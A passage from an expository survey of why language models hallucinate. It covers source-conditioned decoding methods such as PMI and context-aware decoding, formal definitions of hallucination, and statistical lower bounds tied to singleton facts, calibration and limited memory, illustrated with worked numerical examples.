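The procedure also assumes that the model updates its predictions roughly as a Bayesian would. A Bayesian's predictions have the martingale property, meaning that adding examples drawn from them does not change them on average. If a model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.6, its average probability across many generated continuations should still be 0.6. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate this property on several synthetic tasks, and concluded that they are not Bayesian in general. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents, points out that such tests can be sensitive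 to the wording of the prompt. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models with an exact Bayesian calculation and found that they update inaccurately when they answer directly. Writing out their reasoning first brought all three models tested much closer to the correct result. Because step 1 repeatedly feeds the model its own output, any drift in its predictions directly affects the estimated hallucination rate.

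### Probability with and without the source

When the user supplies a document, one can ask whether the document made a token more probable. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this as the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$\text{PMI}(y; s) = \log_2 p(y \mid s) - \log_2 p(y)$$

Both terms also depend on the text written so far. PMI is the number of bits by which the source reduces the token's surprisal. It is zero if the source leaves the token's probability unchanged and negative if the source lowers it.

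Suppose a model trained on British news is summarising an article about a warehouse fire in Hexham, a small town in the north of England. It has written "A fire has broken out at a warehouse in", and three of the candidates for the next word are these:

| Next word | Probability with the article | Probability without it | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.42 bits |
| Hexham | 0.25 | 0.001 | 7.97 bits |
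| Hexagon | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 9.97 bits |

Greedy decoding picks "London", even though the article made it less likely. Its probability is high only because British news mentions London so often. PMI ranks "Hexham" far above "London" but ranks "Hexagon" above both, because PMI measures only how much the article raises a word's probability, and a word can become a thousand times more likely and still be very unlikely. A workable method therefore has to combine PMI with ordinary probability.

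Working on news summaries, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, proposed that uncertain models fall back on text that was frequent in training. Their decoding method subtracts a share λ of the source-free log-probability, but only when the entropy *H* of the next-token distribution reaches a threshold τ:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid s) - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}\{H \ge \tau\} \cdot \log p(y)$$

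The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. The best λ for one of the two models was 0.13. If the entropy is above the threshold, this value is enough to put "Hexham" first in the example (−0.69, against −1.56 for "London" and −10.2 for "Hexagon").

To test the link with uncertainty, they used 500 BBC articles whose one-sentence summaries already had labels for unsupported passages. In both models, average entropy was higher at the first token of an unsupported passage than at supported tokens (3.11 versus 2.39 in one model). Later tokens in the unsupported passages had about the same entropy as supported tokens.

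The benefit for generated summaries was small. One automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.155 to 0.167 in the weaker model and from 0.126 to 0.128 in the stronger one, while another measure fell in both. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first measure more because its developers trained it on the same kind of data, but they did not have people judge the summaries. In one of their sample outputs, the weaker model still wrote, using the new method, that a crash "killed a couple", when the article was about a driver who killed a motorcyclist.

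In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) suspected that an article's topic leads the model to write whatever is common in texts on that topic. Their method therefore compares a token's probability with its probability within the topic instead of across all text. They report more faithful summaries on the same BBC dataset.

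### Unsupported but true

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, applied a similar comparison to the entities in a summary (names, places, dates and numbers). An entity's prior probability is its probability given the rest of the summary, and its posterior probability is its probability given both the rest of the summary and the article. They expected the article to raise a false entity's probability only a little.

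In 800 machine-written summaries of BBC articles, about 68 per cent of the 2,838 labelled entities had support in the article, 15.5 per cent were unsupported but true, and 14.8 per cent were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. The remaining 2 per cent, which misused information from the article, were set aside. Slightly more than half of the unsupported entities were therefore true. For example, one summary correctly named European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, though the article referred only to "Mr Juncker".

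A simple classifier that used an entity's prior and posterior probabilities, plus whether the entity appears in the article, was 91 per cent accurate on factuality. A rule that labelled an entity false whenever it was missing from the article and its prior exceeded its posterior was 85 per cent accurate. The probabilities added very little to predicting whether an entity had support. The classifier was 93.1 per cent accurate on that task, compared with 92.9 per cent for just checking whether the entity appears in the article.

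The comparison with the prior also contributed less than the idea behind it suggests, because most of the information was in the posterior, the probability given the article. Removing the prior lowered the classifier's F1 score for factuality (a measure that combines precision and recall) only from 81.8 to 80.1, while removing the posterior lowered it to 70.3.

That probability depended on the training text. When Cao and colleagues calculated posteriors with a model trained on a different news collection, many of the true but unsupported entities went from highly probable to very improbable, because the second model's training text did not cover them.

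### Context-aware decoding and its successors

Instead of detecting such tokens afterwards, a decoder can use the comparison to choose tokens in the first place. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the LLaMA model a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many it had won. The model answered "Two", which had been right when its training data was collected. Their method, context-aware decoding, multiplies each token's probability by a power of the ratio that PMI measures:

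$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y \mid s, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid s, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a larger α gives more weight to the source. With α = 0.5, all eight models tested produced summaries that scored higher on automatic measures of factual consistency. One such score for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on a standard set of news articles.

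The largest gains came where the document contradicted what the model had learned. In one test set, a random name replaces the true answer in the document, and the model has to give that name. The same LLaMA model's accuracy rose from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent with α = 1. The model became more faithful to the document, but it also gave more answers that were false in the real world.

Context-aware decoding can also spoil a correct answer. If a model is already 90 per cent sure of the right answer without the document, the document cannot make it much surer. A wrong answer that rises from 0.001 to 0.05 gets a ratio of 50. At α = 1 its weight is then 2.5, which beats the right answer's 0.9. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) documents such mistakes. When asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, a model correctly answered "Michael Gambon", with or without a document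 that named him. Context-aware decoding and two adaptive versions of it from 2025 changed the answer to "Richard Harris", the actor who had died.

Tao and Agrawal added a switch that selects which distribution to use for each token. If the document hardly changes the distribution and the model is already confident, the decoder uses the distribution without the document. Otherwise, it uses the distribution with the document if the model is confident when given it. It contrasts the two distributions only when neither condition holds, which happened for 1 to 2 per cent of tokens. In their controlled tests, the switch raised accuracy by between 7 and more than 40 percentage points over the methods it was added to. Removing the contrastive step made almost no difference in a smaller test, so the ratio seems to matter less than choosing when to rely on the document. *Context-Fidelity Boosting*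 (2026) keeps a graded adjustment, raising the scores of tokens that the source supports by an amount that can depend on how far the source shifts the distribution.

Researchers can also test dependence on the source without using probabilities. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with two nearly identical documents, only one of which contains the information needed to answer it. A model that answers correctly in both cases is probably relying on memory.

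### Falsity relative to a reference world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, which Emmy Liu, Varun Gangal and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, leaves probability out. Before anyone can call an output a hallucination, they argue, one has to specify a reference world *W*, which settles what is true. This can be a document, a database or the state of a chess game. One also has to say which part of it the model can see and adopt a policy *P* for conflicts between sources. A truth function *T* then marks each claim *c* as true, false or unknown. Where *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in an output *y*,

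$$y \text{ is a hallucination} \iff T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false for some } c \in C(y)$$

In one of their examples, a news article reports TechCorp's quarterly revenue as $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected. A model's summary gives the revenue correctly but adds that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that its chief executive praised the strong performance. The reference world is the article, the model can see all of it, and the policy is that no outside knowledge overrides it. Both added claims are false, so the summary is a hallucination whether the model gave their wording a probability of 0.9 or 0.01.

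Whether a claim counts as a hallucination can depend on the reference world. In the bridge example, "1931" is false if the reference is the city's record and true if it is the guidebook. The definition is also narrower than the usual one for summaries, because a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts is unknown, not false. Under this definition, Juncker's first name and title are not hallucinations if the article is the only reference.

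Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as an inaccurate internal picture of the world, and they set aside cases where a model is uncertain but training has rewarded confident answers. Their formal definition is in tension with this description because it depends only on the output. A false statement therefore counts as hallucination whatever caused it, and a lucky guess does not.

They also reply to the view that hallucination is mainly a failure of calibration. An agent operating a web page might have a representation of the page that lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it may admit that it does not know how to proceed. This avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsent.

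A definition in terms of logic has difficulties of its own, which are the subject of an essay by van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*. The essay starts with systems that turn structured data into sentences. When the data describes a restaurant as Italian and cheap, existing definitions disagree about which outputs are hallucinations and group together different kinds of error. Van Deemter proposes checking whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output:

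| Output | Relation to the input |
|---|---|
| "an affordable Italian restaurant" | Each follows from the other |
| "an Italian restaurant" | Too weak, as it omits the price |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | Too strong, as it adds something |
| "a veggie restaurant" | Neither follows from the other, but both could be true |
| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Contradicts the input |

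The scheme fully works only if the task is to express everything in the input. A summary should leave things out, and an open question comes with no input for the answer to express. Treating all the training data as the input would not solve this, because the data contains contradictions. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so no statement would count as a hallucination.

Another hard case is information that is missing from the input but very probable given it. Van Deemter leaves open whether such additions are hallucinations. If the input describes a restaurant as Italian and the output adds that it serves pasta, the output is too strong under the logical scheme. Under PMI, the addition would probably count as supported, since "Italian" makes pasta more likely.

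### What a probabilistic definition gains and loses

The main advantage of a probabilistic definition is that it lets one measure hallucination without labels. PMI requires two probabilities for each token, and the posterior hallucination rate requires only samples and their log-probabilities. By contrast, Cao and colleagues had five people check which entities were true, often by searching Google or Wikipedia. A distribution can also represent contradictory training data, where classical logic fails, such as when 80 per cent of websites give one year and 20 per cent another.

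These measurements require access to the model's probabilities, which some companies withhold. For this reason, Tao and Agrawal could not run any of the contrastive decoders on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2. Someone also has to choose a cut-off, and the change from ε = 0.05 to ε = 0.75 shows how much that choice can matter.

The larger loss is the connection between probability and truth. That connection holds only under the true process behind the task, and only if that process produces true answers. Nobody can observe this process directly, so the posterior hallucination rate uses the model's own predictions instead. If a model has learned the guidebook's date for the bridge and nothing in the prompt corrects it, "1931" will probably remain likely under every extended prompt. The estimated hallucination rate will then be close to zero even though the answer is wrong.

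## Why next-token training produces false statements

When a model gives the guidebook's wrong year for the bridge, it is predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards. Pretraining is self-supervised, meaning that the correct answers are the tokens that came next in the text, and nobody labels statements as true or false. Explaining why a model trained this way makes things up also requires the premise that its training data is finite. The common explanation, that the model must always output something, omits this premise.

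### The cross-entropy objective

Write *p* for the distribution of real text and *q* for the model's distribution. The cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here *x* ranges over whole texts. Training cannot change *H*(*p*), the entropy of real text. The KL divergence, the extra surprisal from using *q* instead of *p*, is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the distribution of real text exactly, and neither term measures whether a text is true.

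Suppose that 80 per cent of the websites that date the bridge say 1931 and the other 20 per cent give the correct year, 1932. A model that assigns 0.8 to 1931 and 0.2 to 1932 has the lowest possible loss, 0.72 bits. Swapping the two probabilities would make its sampled answers right four times in five but would raise the loss to 1.92 bits.

Models pick up people's mistakes in this way, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that bad data is only part of the cause. If every training text were true, *p* would give falsehoods a probability of zero. A model that minimized the training objective would match *p*, so it would not hallucinate.

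Real models do not reach that minimum, because they see only a sample of the text that people write. If a model gives zero probability to a true statement that later appears in new text, its loss is infinite. If it instead puts 20 per cent of its probability on falsehoods and divides the rest in the same proportions as real text, its loss rises by only log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits per statement. To predict new text well, a model must therefore give some probability to true statements it has not seen. If it cannot tell them from false ones, it will give some probability to false ones too.

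*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gives an example sentence that begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". People often write sentences like this, so a good predictor, such as one that suggests the next word on a phone, should give them some probability. But a model that generates such a sentence at random will almost certainly state something false.

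The errors come from fitting a distribution to a limited sample of language, not from predicting one token at a time. By the chain rule, a model trained to predict whole texts at once would have the same objective.

### Whether a model has to answer

The softmax requires a model to output tokens, but this does not force it to make false statements, because the model can learn to write "I don't know". A model that gave this response to every question would never state a falsehood.

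Pretraining does little to teach abstention where a model needs it, though. People mostly write about things they know, and they rarely break off a sentence to admit that they have no idea how it ends. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that adding abstentions to the training text would not solve the problem either. (Their article appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and is a revised version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.)

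A model trained on text learns how often writers say that a fact is unknown, which depends on what the writers knew and not on what the model has learned. Suppose that 90 per cent of texts about a person's birthday give the date and 10 per cent say it is unknown. A model whose training data did not include the date can match these proportions by saying it is unknown 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picking a date at random. Almost 90 per cent of its responses will then be false.

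*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Training after pretraining can make models abstain more. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but it still scores slightly lower when answers are graded only as right or wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to adjust to a risk threshold. Their hallucination rate on hard mathematics problems fell quickly as the threshold rose, reaching zero at the highest threshold. A zero rate means little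 by itself, because a system that abstains on every input trivially avoids hallucination, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes. It is harder to abstain selectively and still answer the questions a model can get right.

### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala's argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, which no one can work out from other facts. Arithmetic is different, because a model can learn rules that settle whether 572 is less than 120,523. A model's only evidence for an arbitrary fact is whether it has seen that fact, so it matters how much probability the model should keep for facts it hasn't seen.

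The Good–Turing estimate, devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953, estimates how often new documents will state facts missing from a collection. Suppose a thousand documents each state one fact, and 200 of these facts appear in only one document. If a document is removed at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that its fact is missing from the other 999. A new document should be in nearly the same position as the removed one, so about 20 per cent of new documents will state facts missing from the collection. This fraction, 200 in 1,000, is called the monofact rate or singleton rate.

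A good predictor should therefore give unseen facts about 20 per cent of its probability. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data offers no way to distinguish unseen facts from unseen falsehoods, which are far more numerous. For every true account of someone's lunch there are a great many false ones, so nearly all of the 20 per cent falls on falsehoods. Under their assumptions, the following holds for at least 99 per cent of training sets:

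$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and the vertical bars denote the number of facts and the number of possible falsehoods. The last two terms are small when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. With 100 million documents, the final term is 0.0007.

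Calibration in this formula means that the model's probabilities match frequencies in text, not how often its answers are right. To check it, one groups together all statements that the model gives the same probability, then tests whether each group makes up the same share of real text as of the model's output. Miscalibration is the total probability that would have to move between groups to make these shares match.

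Kalai and Vempala apply this test to facts rather than tokens, because token-level calibration is a poor indicator of truth. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produce gibberish.

The bound assumes that every training document is true, the world does not change, and the model generates text without a prompt. These conditions should make errors rarer than they are in practice. But the bound does not cover all hallucinations. A model summarizing a supplied article could in principle check each statement against the article, so there is no statistical reason for the summary to be unfaithful.

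References to books and articles are another exception. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's web page, in a curriculum vitae and in several indexes, so the monofact rate for references should be low. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

### The "Is it valid?" classifier

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* and the *Nature* article derive a more general bound that also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. They compare generating text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. They divide a set of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. The pretraining data contains only valid texts.

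The classification test mixes two kinds of text in equal parts. Half are valid texts, which turn up as often as they do in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text if its probability for that text exceeds a threshold and rejects it otherwise:

$$\text{accept } x \iff \hat p(x) > \frac{1}{|E|}$$

The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its output evenly over the errors. If err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_IIV is its error rate on the "Is it valid?" test, then

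$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability that text generated by the model lies above the threshold and the probability that real text does.

The proof considers texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's only mistakes are accepting errors. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much.

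Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. These make up some share *r* of real text and so add *r*/2 to the classification error. If δ is zero, the model also generates texts from below the threshold with probability *r*. At most |*V*| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid texts account for only a little of *r* and the rest must be errors.

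The bound can be very tight, as with the birthday of someone missing from the training data. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. If the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, and the classifier rejects them all. It is right about every error and wrong about the valid date, so err_IIV is one half. With δ at zero, the bound puts the model's error rate at no less than 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

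The classifier's threshold is the important part for the account of hallucination as low-probability text. If false texts were reliably less probable than true ones, a suitable threshold would separate them. If the threshold of 1/|*E*| separated them perfectly and δ were zero, all the model's probability would lie on valid texts and it would never hallucinate. The theorem guarantees errors when a likelihood threshold cannot separate true texts from false ones. This happens in the birthday example because the true birthday has exactly the same low probability as each false one.

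The bound gives only a minimum hallucination rate, so a model that does well on the classification test can still hallucinate often. Suppose a model gives one popular falsehood a probability of 0.3 and classifies everything else correctly. That falsehood adds just 1/(2|*E*|) to the classification error, but the model states it 30 per cent of the time.

A classifier can also fail because the model is too simple. A trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether the sentence starts with "She" or "He". If both openings are equally common and the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has. In a milder case, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its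 reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

The term δ should be small after pretraining. If a model puts too little probability on texts above the threshold, multiplying their probabilities by a factor slightly greater than one, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss as this factor changes. The slope is zero at a minimum, so training should leave δ close to zero if the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. Even a model that gives every text the same probability would have a small δ.

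### The singleton bound for birthdays

Applying the classifier to arbitrary facts gives a version of Kalai and Vempala's bound that includes prompts and abstentions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

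$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention.

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses the fact that a model's output cannot depend on answers it has never seen. The correct answers to unseen questions can therefore be treated as if they were chosen after training. Whatever the classifier decides about those answers, its expected error on them is one half. Doubling this gives a generation error rate equal to the probability of meeting an unseen question, which the singleton rate estimates.

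For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the singleton rate is 0.2, the size of the training set makes a large difference:

| Training examples, *N* | Sampling term | Lower bound, with δ = 0 | Upper bound for one calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None (the formula gives −0.135) | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |

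The often-quoted rule that a singleton rate of 20 per cent means a hallucination rate of at least 20 per cent is an approximation for very large *N*, the number of training examples. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8 per cent, and any miscalibration lowers it further. Each example is a question with its response, not a token, so a model trained on trillions of tokens may still have a fairly small *N* for birthdays.

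The last column comes from the second half of the theorem, which describes a calibrated model that nearly reaches the lower bound. This model memorises every answer it has seen, even once, so it makes no mistakes on singletons. For unseen questions, it abstains as often as abstentions appear in the text and otherwise guesses. All its errors concern facts missing from the training data, and singletons matter only because their number indicates how many such facts there are. Real models may also forget or confuse facts they have seen once, but that is a separate source of error.

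### Testing the bound on films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appears in the training data. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a list from the film database IMDb, giving an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. Each model trained on 10,000 of these lists, drawn with replacement, and then generated 10,000 of its own. A generated list counted as a hallucination if it matched no real film entry.

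As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50 per cent. This slope of one half does not refute the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to what should happen and did not strictly check it. Some of the errors probably come from the simplicity of bigram models. After the genre "Drama", such a model can continue with the year of any drama, because it predicts the year from the genre alone.

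Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models miscalibrated, while keeping the monofact rate fixed, by giving extra weight to a subset of the training examples. Adding weight to 312 examples, about 6 per cent of a set of 5,000, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect disappeared when they added the same weight to every example, because this left the proportions unchanged.

A second experiment trained four neural networks on 10,000 invented biographies with seven details each, including a birth date, a home town and an employer. The models were two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, all small and old by current standards. In the smaller T5 model, with a monofact rate of 27.65 per cent, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucination by about 40 per cent, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Under ordinary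 training, accuracy kept improving slowly but the hallucination rate stayed high.

In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it, but only by 8 to 10 per cent, and repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the models. The GPT-2 results matter because current chatbots generally share GPT-2's left-to-right design. The experiment supports the link between rare facts and hallucination better than it supports repetition as a remedy. It also shows that miscalibration does not reduce hallucination by itself. Moving probability towards facts the model has already learned well seems to help, but it could also make the model mention those facts too often.

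Miao and Kearns's test is not fully independent of Kalai and Vempala's theory. They thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the version published in February 2026 lists two reviewers with matching initials and affiliations.

### Models that escape the bounds

All these bounds allow models that never hallucinate, as long as they are badly calibrated. One example is a model that always answers "I don't know" when asked about the person whose birthday appears in 90 per cent of the relevant texts. The model gives this abstention a probability of 1, but its probability in real text is only 0.1, so δ is 0.9. The classifier rejects the correct date, which makes err_IIV 0.45. The bound is then 0.9 − 2/364 − 0.9, which is slightly below zero, so it allows an error rate of zero.

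A model that only repeats documents from an error-free training set also avoids hallucinating, but it is miscalibrated. If 20 per cent of new text states unseen facts and the model gives them no probability, its miscalibration is at least 0.2, which is enough to cancel a monofact rate of 0.2 in the lower bound on hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a more useful example, a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. OpenAI's summary of the paper likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

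Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reach an optimistic conclusion from different assumptions. They respond to inevitability proofs that resemble the one by Mohsin and colleagues but show that every model fails on infinitely many inputs. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, if the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the numbers from 20 upwards have a combined probability of less than one in a million.

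Suzuki and colleagues use an algorithm they call the Rote Memorizer to show that hallucination can be just as rare. It stores every question and answer in its training data, returns the stored answer when given one of those questions, and returns an empty string otherwise. Very long questions are rare, so the probability of failure becomes arbitrarily small once the data includes nearly all the shorter ones.

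Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this takes an enormous amount of data. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows more than 10²⁸ possible inputs of up to 20 characters. The result refutes the claim that failure on infinitely many inputs explains the errors people see, but it does not give a feasible way to train a chatbot.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that the training documents come from the same distribution as the text the model has to match, although Suzuki and colleagues set it aside because they take it to concern training data that differs from the real world. The two results agree because, as the training data grows to include almost every question, the probability of meeting an unseen one approaches zero, and the singleton bound falls with it.

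### Saying something new

A model could escape the bounds by being badly calibrated, but it might then have to give up saying anything new. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a version of this within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They say a model innovates if it gives nonzero probability to statements outside its training data, and they define its innovation rate as the total probability of those statements. Since the training data contains only true statements, a model that hallucinates must also innovate.

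The reverse is almost always true as well. Let *K* be the maximum number of facts in the world and |*U*| the number of unseen statements. With a probability of at least 1 − η, for any η between *K*/|*U*| and 1,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

If there are a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, then with 99 per cent probability, at least 99.99 per cent of the model's innovation is hallucination. The inequality does not depend on calibration or the size of the training set, so making the model less calibrated or training it on more data helps only if it makes the model innovate less.

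This result depends on a strong assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for statements about what strangers ate for lunch. It fails when a model can infer new truths, for example by adding two numbers that never appeared together in training. The framework also treats a statement as true only if it could appear in the source of the training data, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a fact that Wikipedia leaves out.

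Das and Srivastava tested whether the link holds when the assumption fails, using *n*-gram models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that judges rejected, whether the judges were people or language models. But the judges assessed only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true. The experiment therefore shows that simple models often produce nonsense when they depart from their training data, but it is weaker evidence about plausible falsehoods.

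*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) explains that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced language generation in the limit as a game in 2024. An opponent secretly picks a language, defined here as an infinite set of strings, from a collection that the algorithm knows. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one at a time, and after each one the algorithm must produce a string that the opponent has not yet revealed. The algorithm succeeds if, after some finite time, every string it produces belongs to the language.

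Suppose each language in the collection consists of the multiples of some whole number, and the first examples are 12, 18 and 30. The language could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6. The algorithm can't determine which from these examples, but 24 belongs to all four, so it is a safe new answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm can succeed for every countable collection (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), even though identifying the language is often impossible.

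Such an algorithm keeps producing unseen strings forever but makes only finitely many errors. Das and Srivastava's theorem does not apply to it, because the known collection makes some unseen strings much safer than others. Unlike a pretrained model, the algorithm also does not have to match the frequencies of real text.

But caution can reduce the variety of the output. In the example, an algorithm that outputs only multiples of 6 would not yet produce 14, even if the language is all the even numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm could produce only a vanishing fraction of the language. Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that covers at least half of it, the best possible guarantee because the opponent's examples may use up the other half.

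Panigrahi and colleagues relax the rules to let an algorithm keep making errors, as long as their long-run share stays below a limit β. For every β above zero and up to one, they construct a collection of languages for which an error rate of β is achievable but no lower rate is. They also find a collection for which an algorithm can succeed if it is allowed infinitely many errors with a long-run share of zero, but not if it is allowed only finitely many. For one extreme collection, an opponent can prevent any algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

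All three results require uncountable collections, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers the countable ones. The languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection, because one can list all possible programs. These error rates are therefore not a minimum for practical language models. Those models' hallucinations depend more on whether the training data reveals a pattern, as it does for multiples of 6 but not for birthdays.

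## What limited memory implies

The model that nearly reaches the singleton bound stores every answer in its training data, even those that appear only once. Real models have a fixed number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so they may not have room for every fact. Information theory limits how accurate a memory of a given size can be. Guo and Li (2026) apply these limits to language models in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* and conclude that a model with too little memory uses it best by treating some false claims exactly like true ones.

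### Coding length and lossy compression

A message's surprisal is also the length of its codeword in an efficient code. Suppose four messages have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 are one, two, three and three bits long, matching the messages' surprisals. The average length is 1.75 bits, which is the entropy, and no unambiguous code has a shorter average.

The cross-entropy loss is therefore an average code length, and the KL divergence is the extra length caused by errors in the model's probabilities. Training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

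Lossy compression saves space by allowing errors. Rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits (the rate) needed to keep the average error (the distortion) below a chosen level. Recording fair coin flips exactly takes one bit per flip, but if 11 per cent of them may be wrong when read back, half a bit per flip is enough. These limits hold for every storage method, so they apply to a neural network even if we don't know how it stores facts.

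Several earlier papers attributed hallucination to lossy compression. Guo and Li object that this does not explain why a model with limited memory makes things up instead of simply forgetting.

### A small Bloom filter

They model factual memory as a membership test, which checks whether an item belongs to a stored set. The Bloom filter, which dates from 1970, does this with very little memory. It starts with a row of bits set to 0. To store an item, it calculates a few apparently random positions from the item's text and sets those bits to 1. To test an item, it recalculates the positions and returns "yes" if all of those bits are 1.

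Here is a filter with twelve bits and two positions per claim:

| Claim | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge A opened in 1932 (true) | 2 and 7 | Stored |
| Bridge B opened in 1905 (true) | 4 and 11 | Stored |
| Bridge C opened in 1968 (true) | 7 and 9 | Stored |
| Bridge A opened in 1930 (false) | 3 and 7 | Rejected, because bit 3 is 0 |
| Bridge A opened in 1931 (false) | 4 and 9 | Accepted |

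The filter returns the same "yes" for 1931 as for 1932 because Bridge B happened to set bit 4 and Bridge C happened to set bit 9. It never rejects a stored fact, but with five of the twelve bits set, it accepts a random false claim with probability (5/12)², or about 17 per cent.

A better design could reduce the error rate, but only up to a point. If a memory recognises every stored fact and accepts a fraction ε of false claims, then for a large set of facts scattered among far more falsehoods,

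$$\text{bits per fact} \ge \log_2 \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

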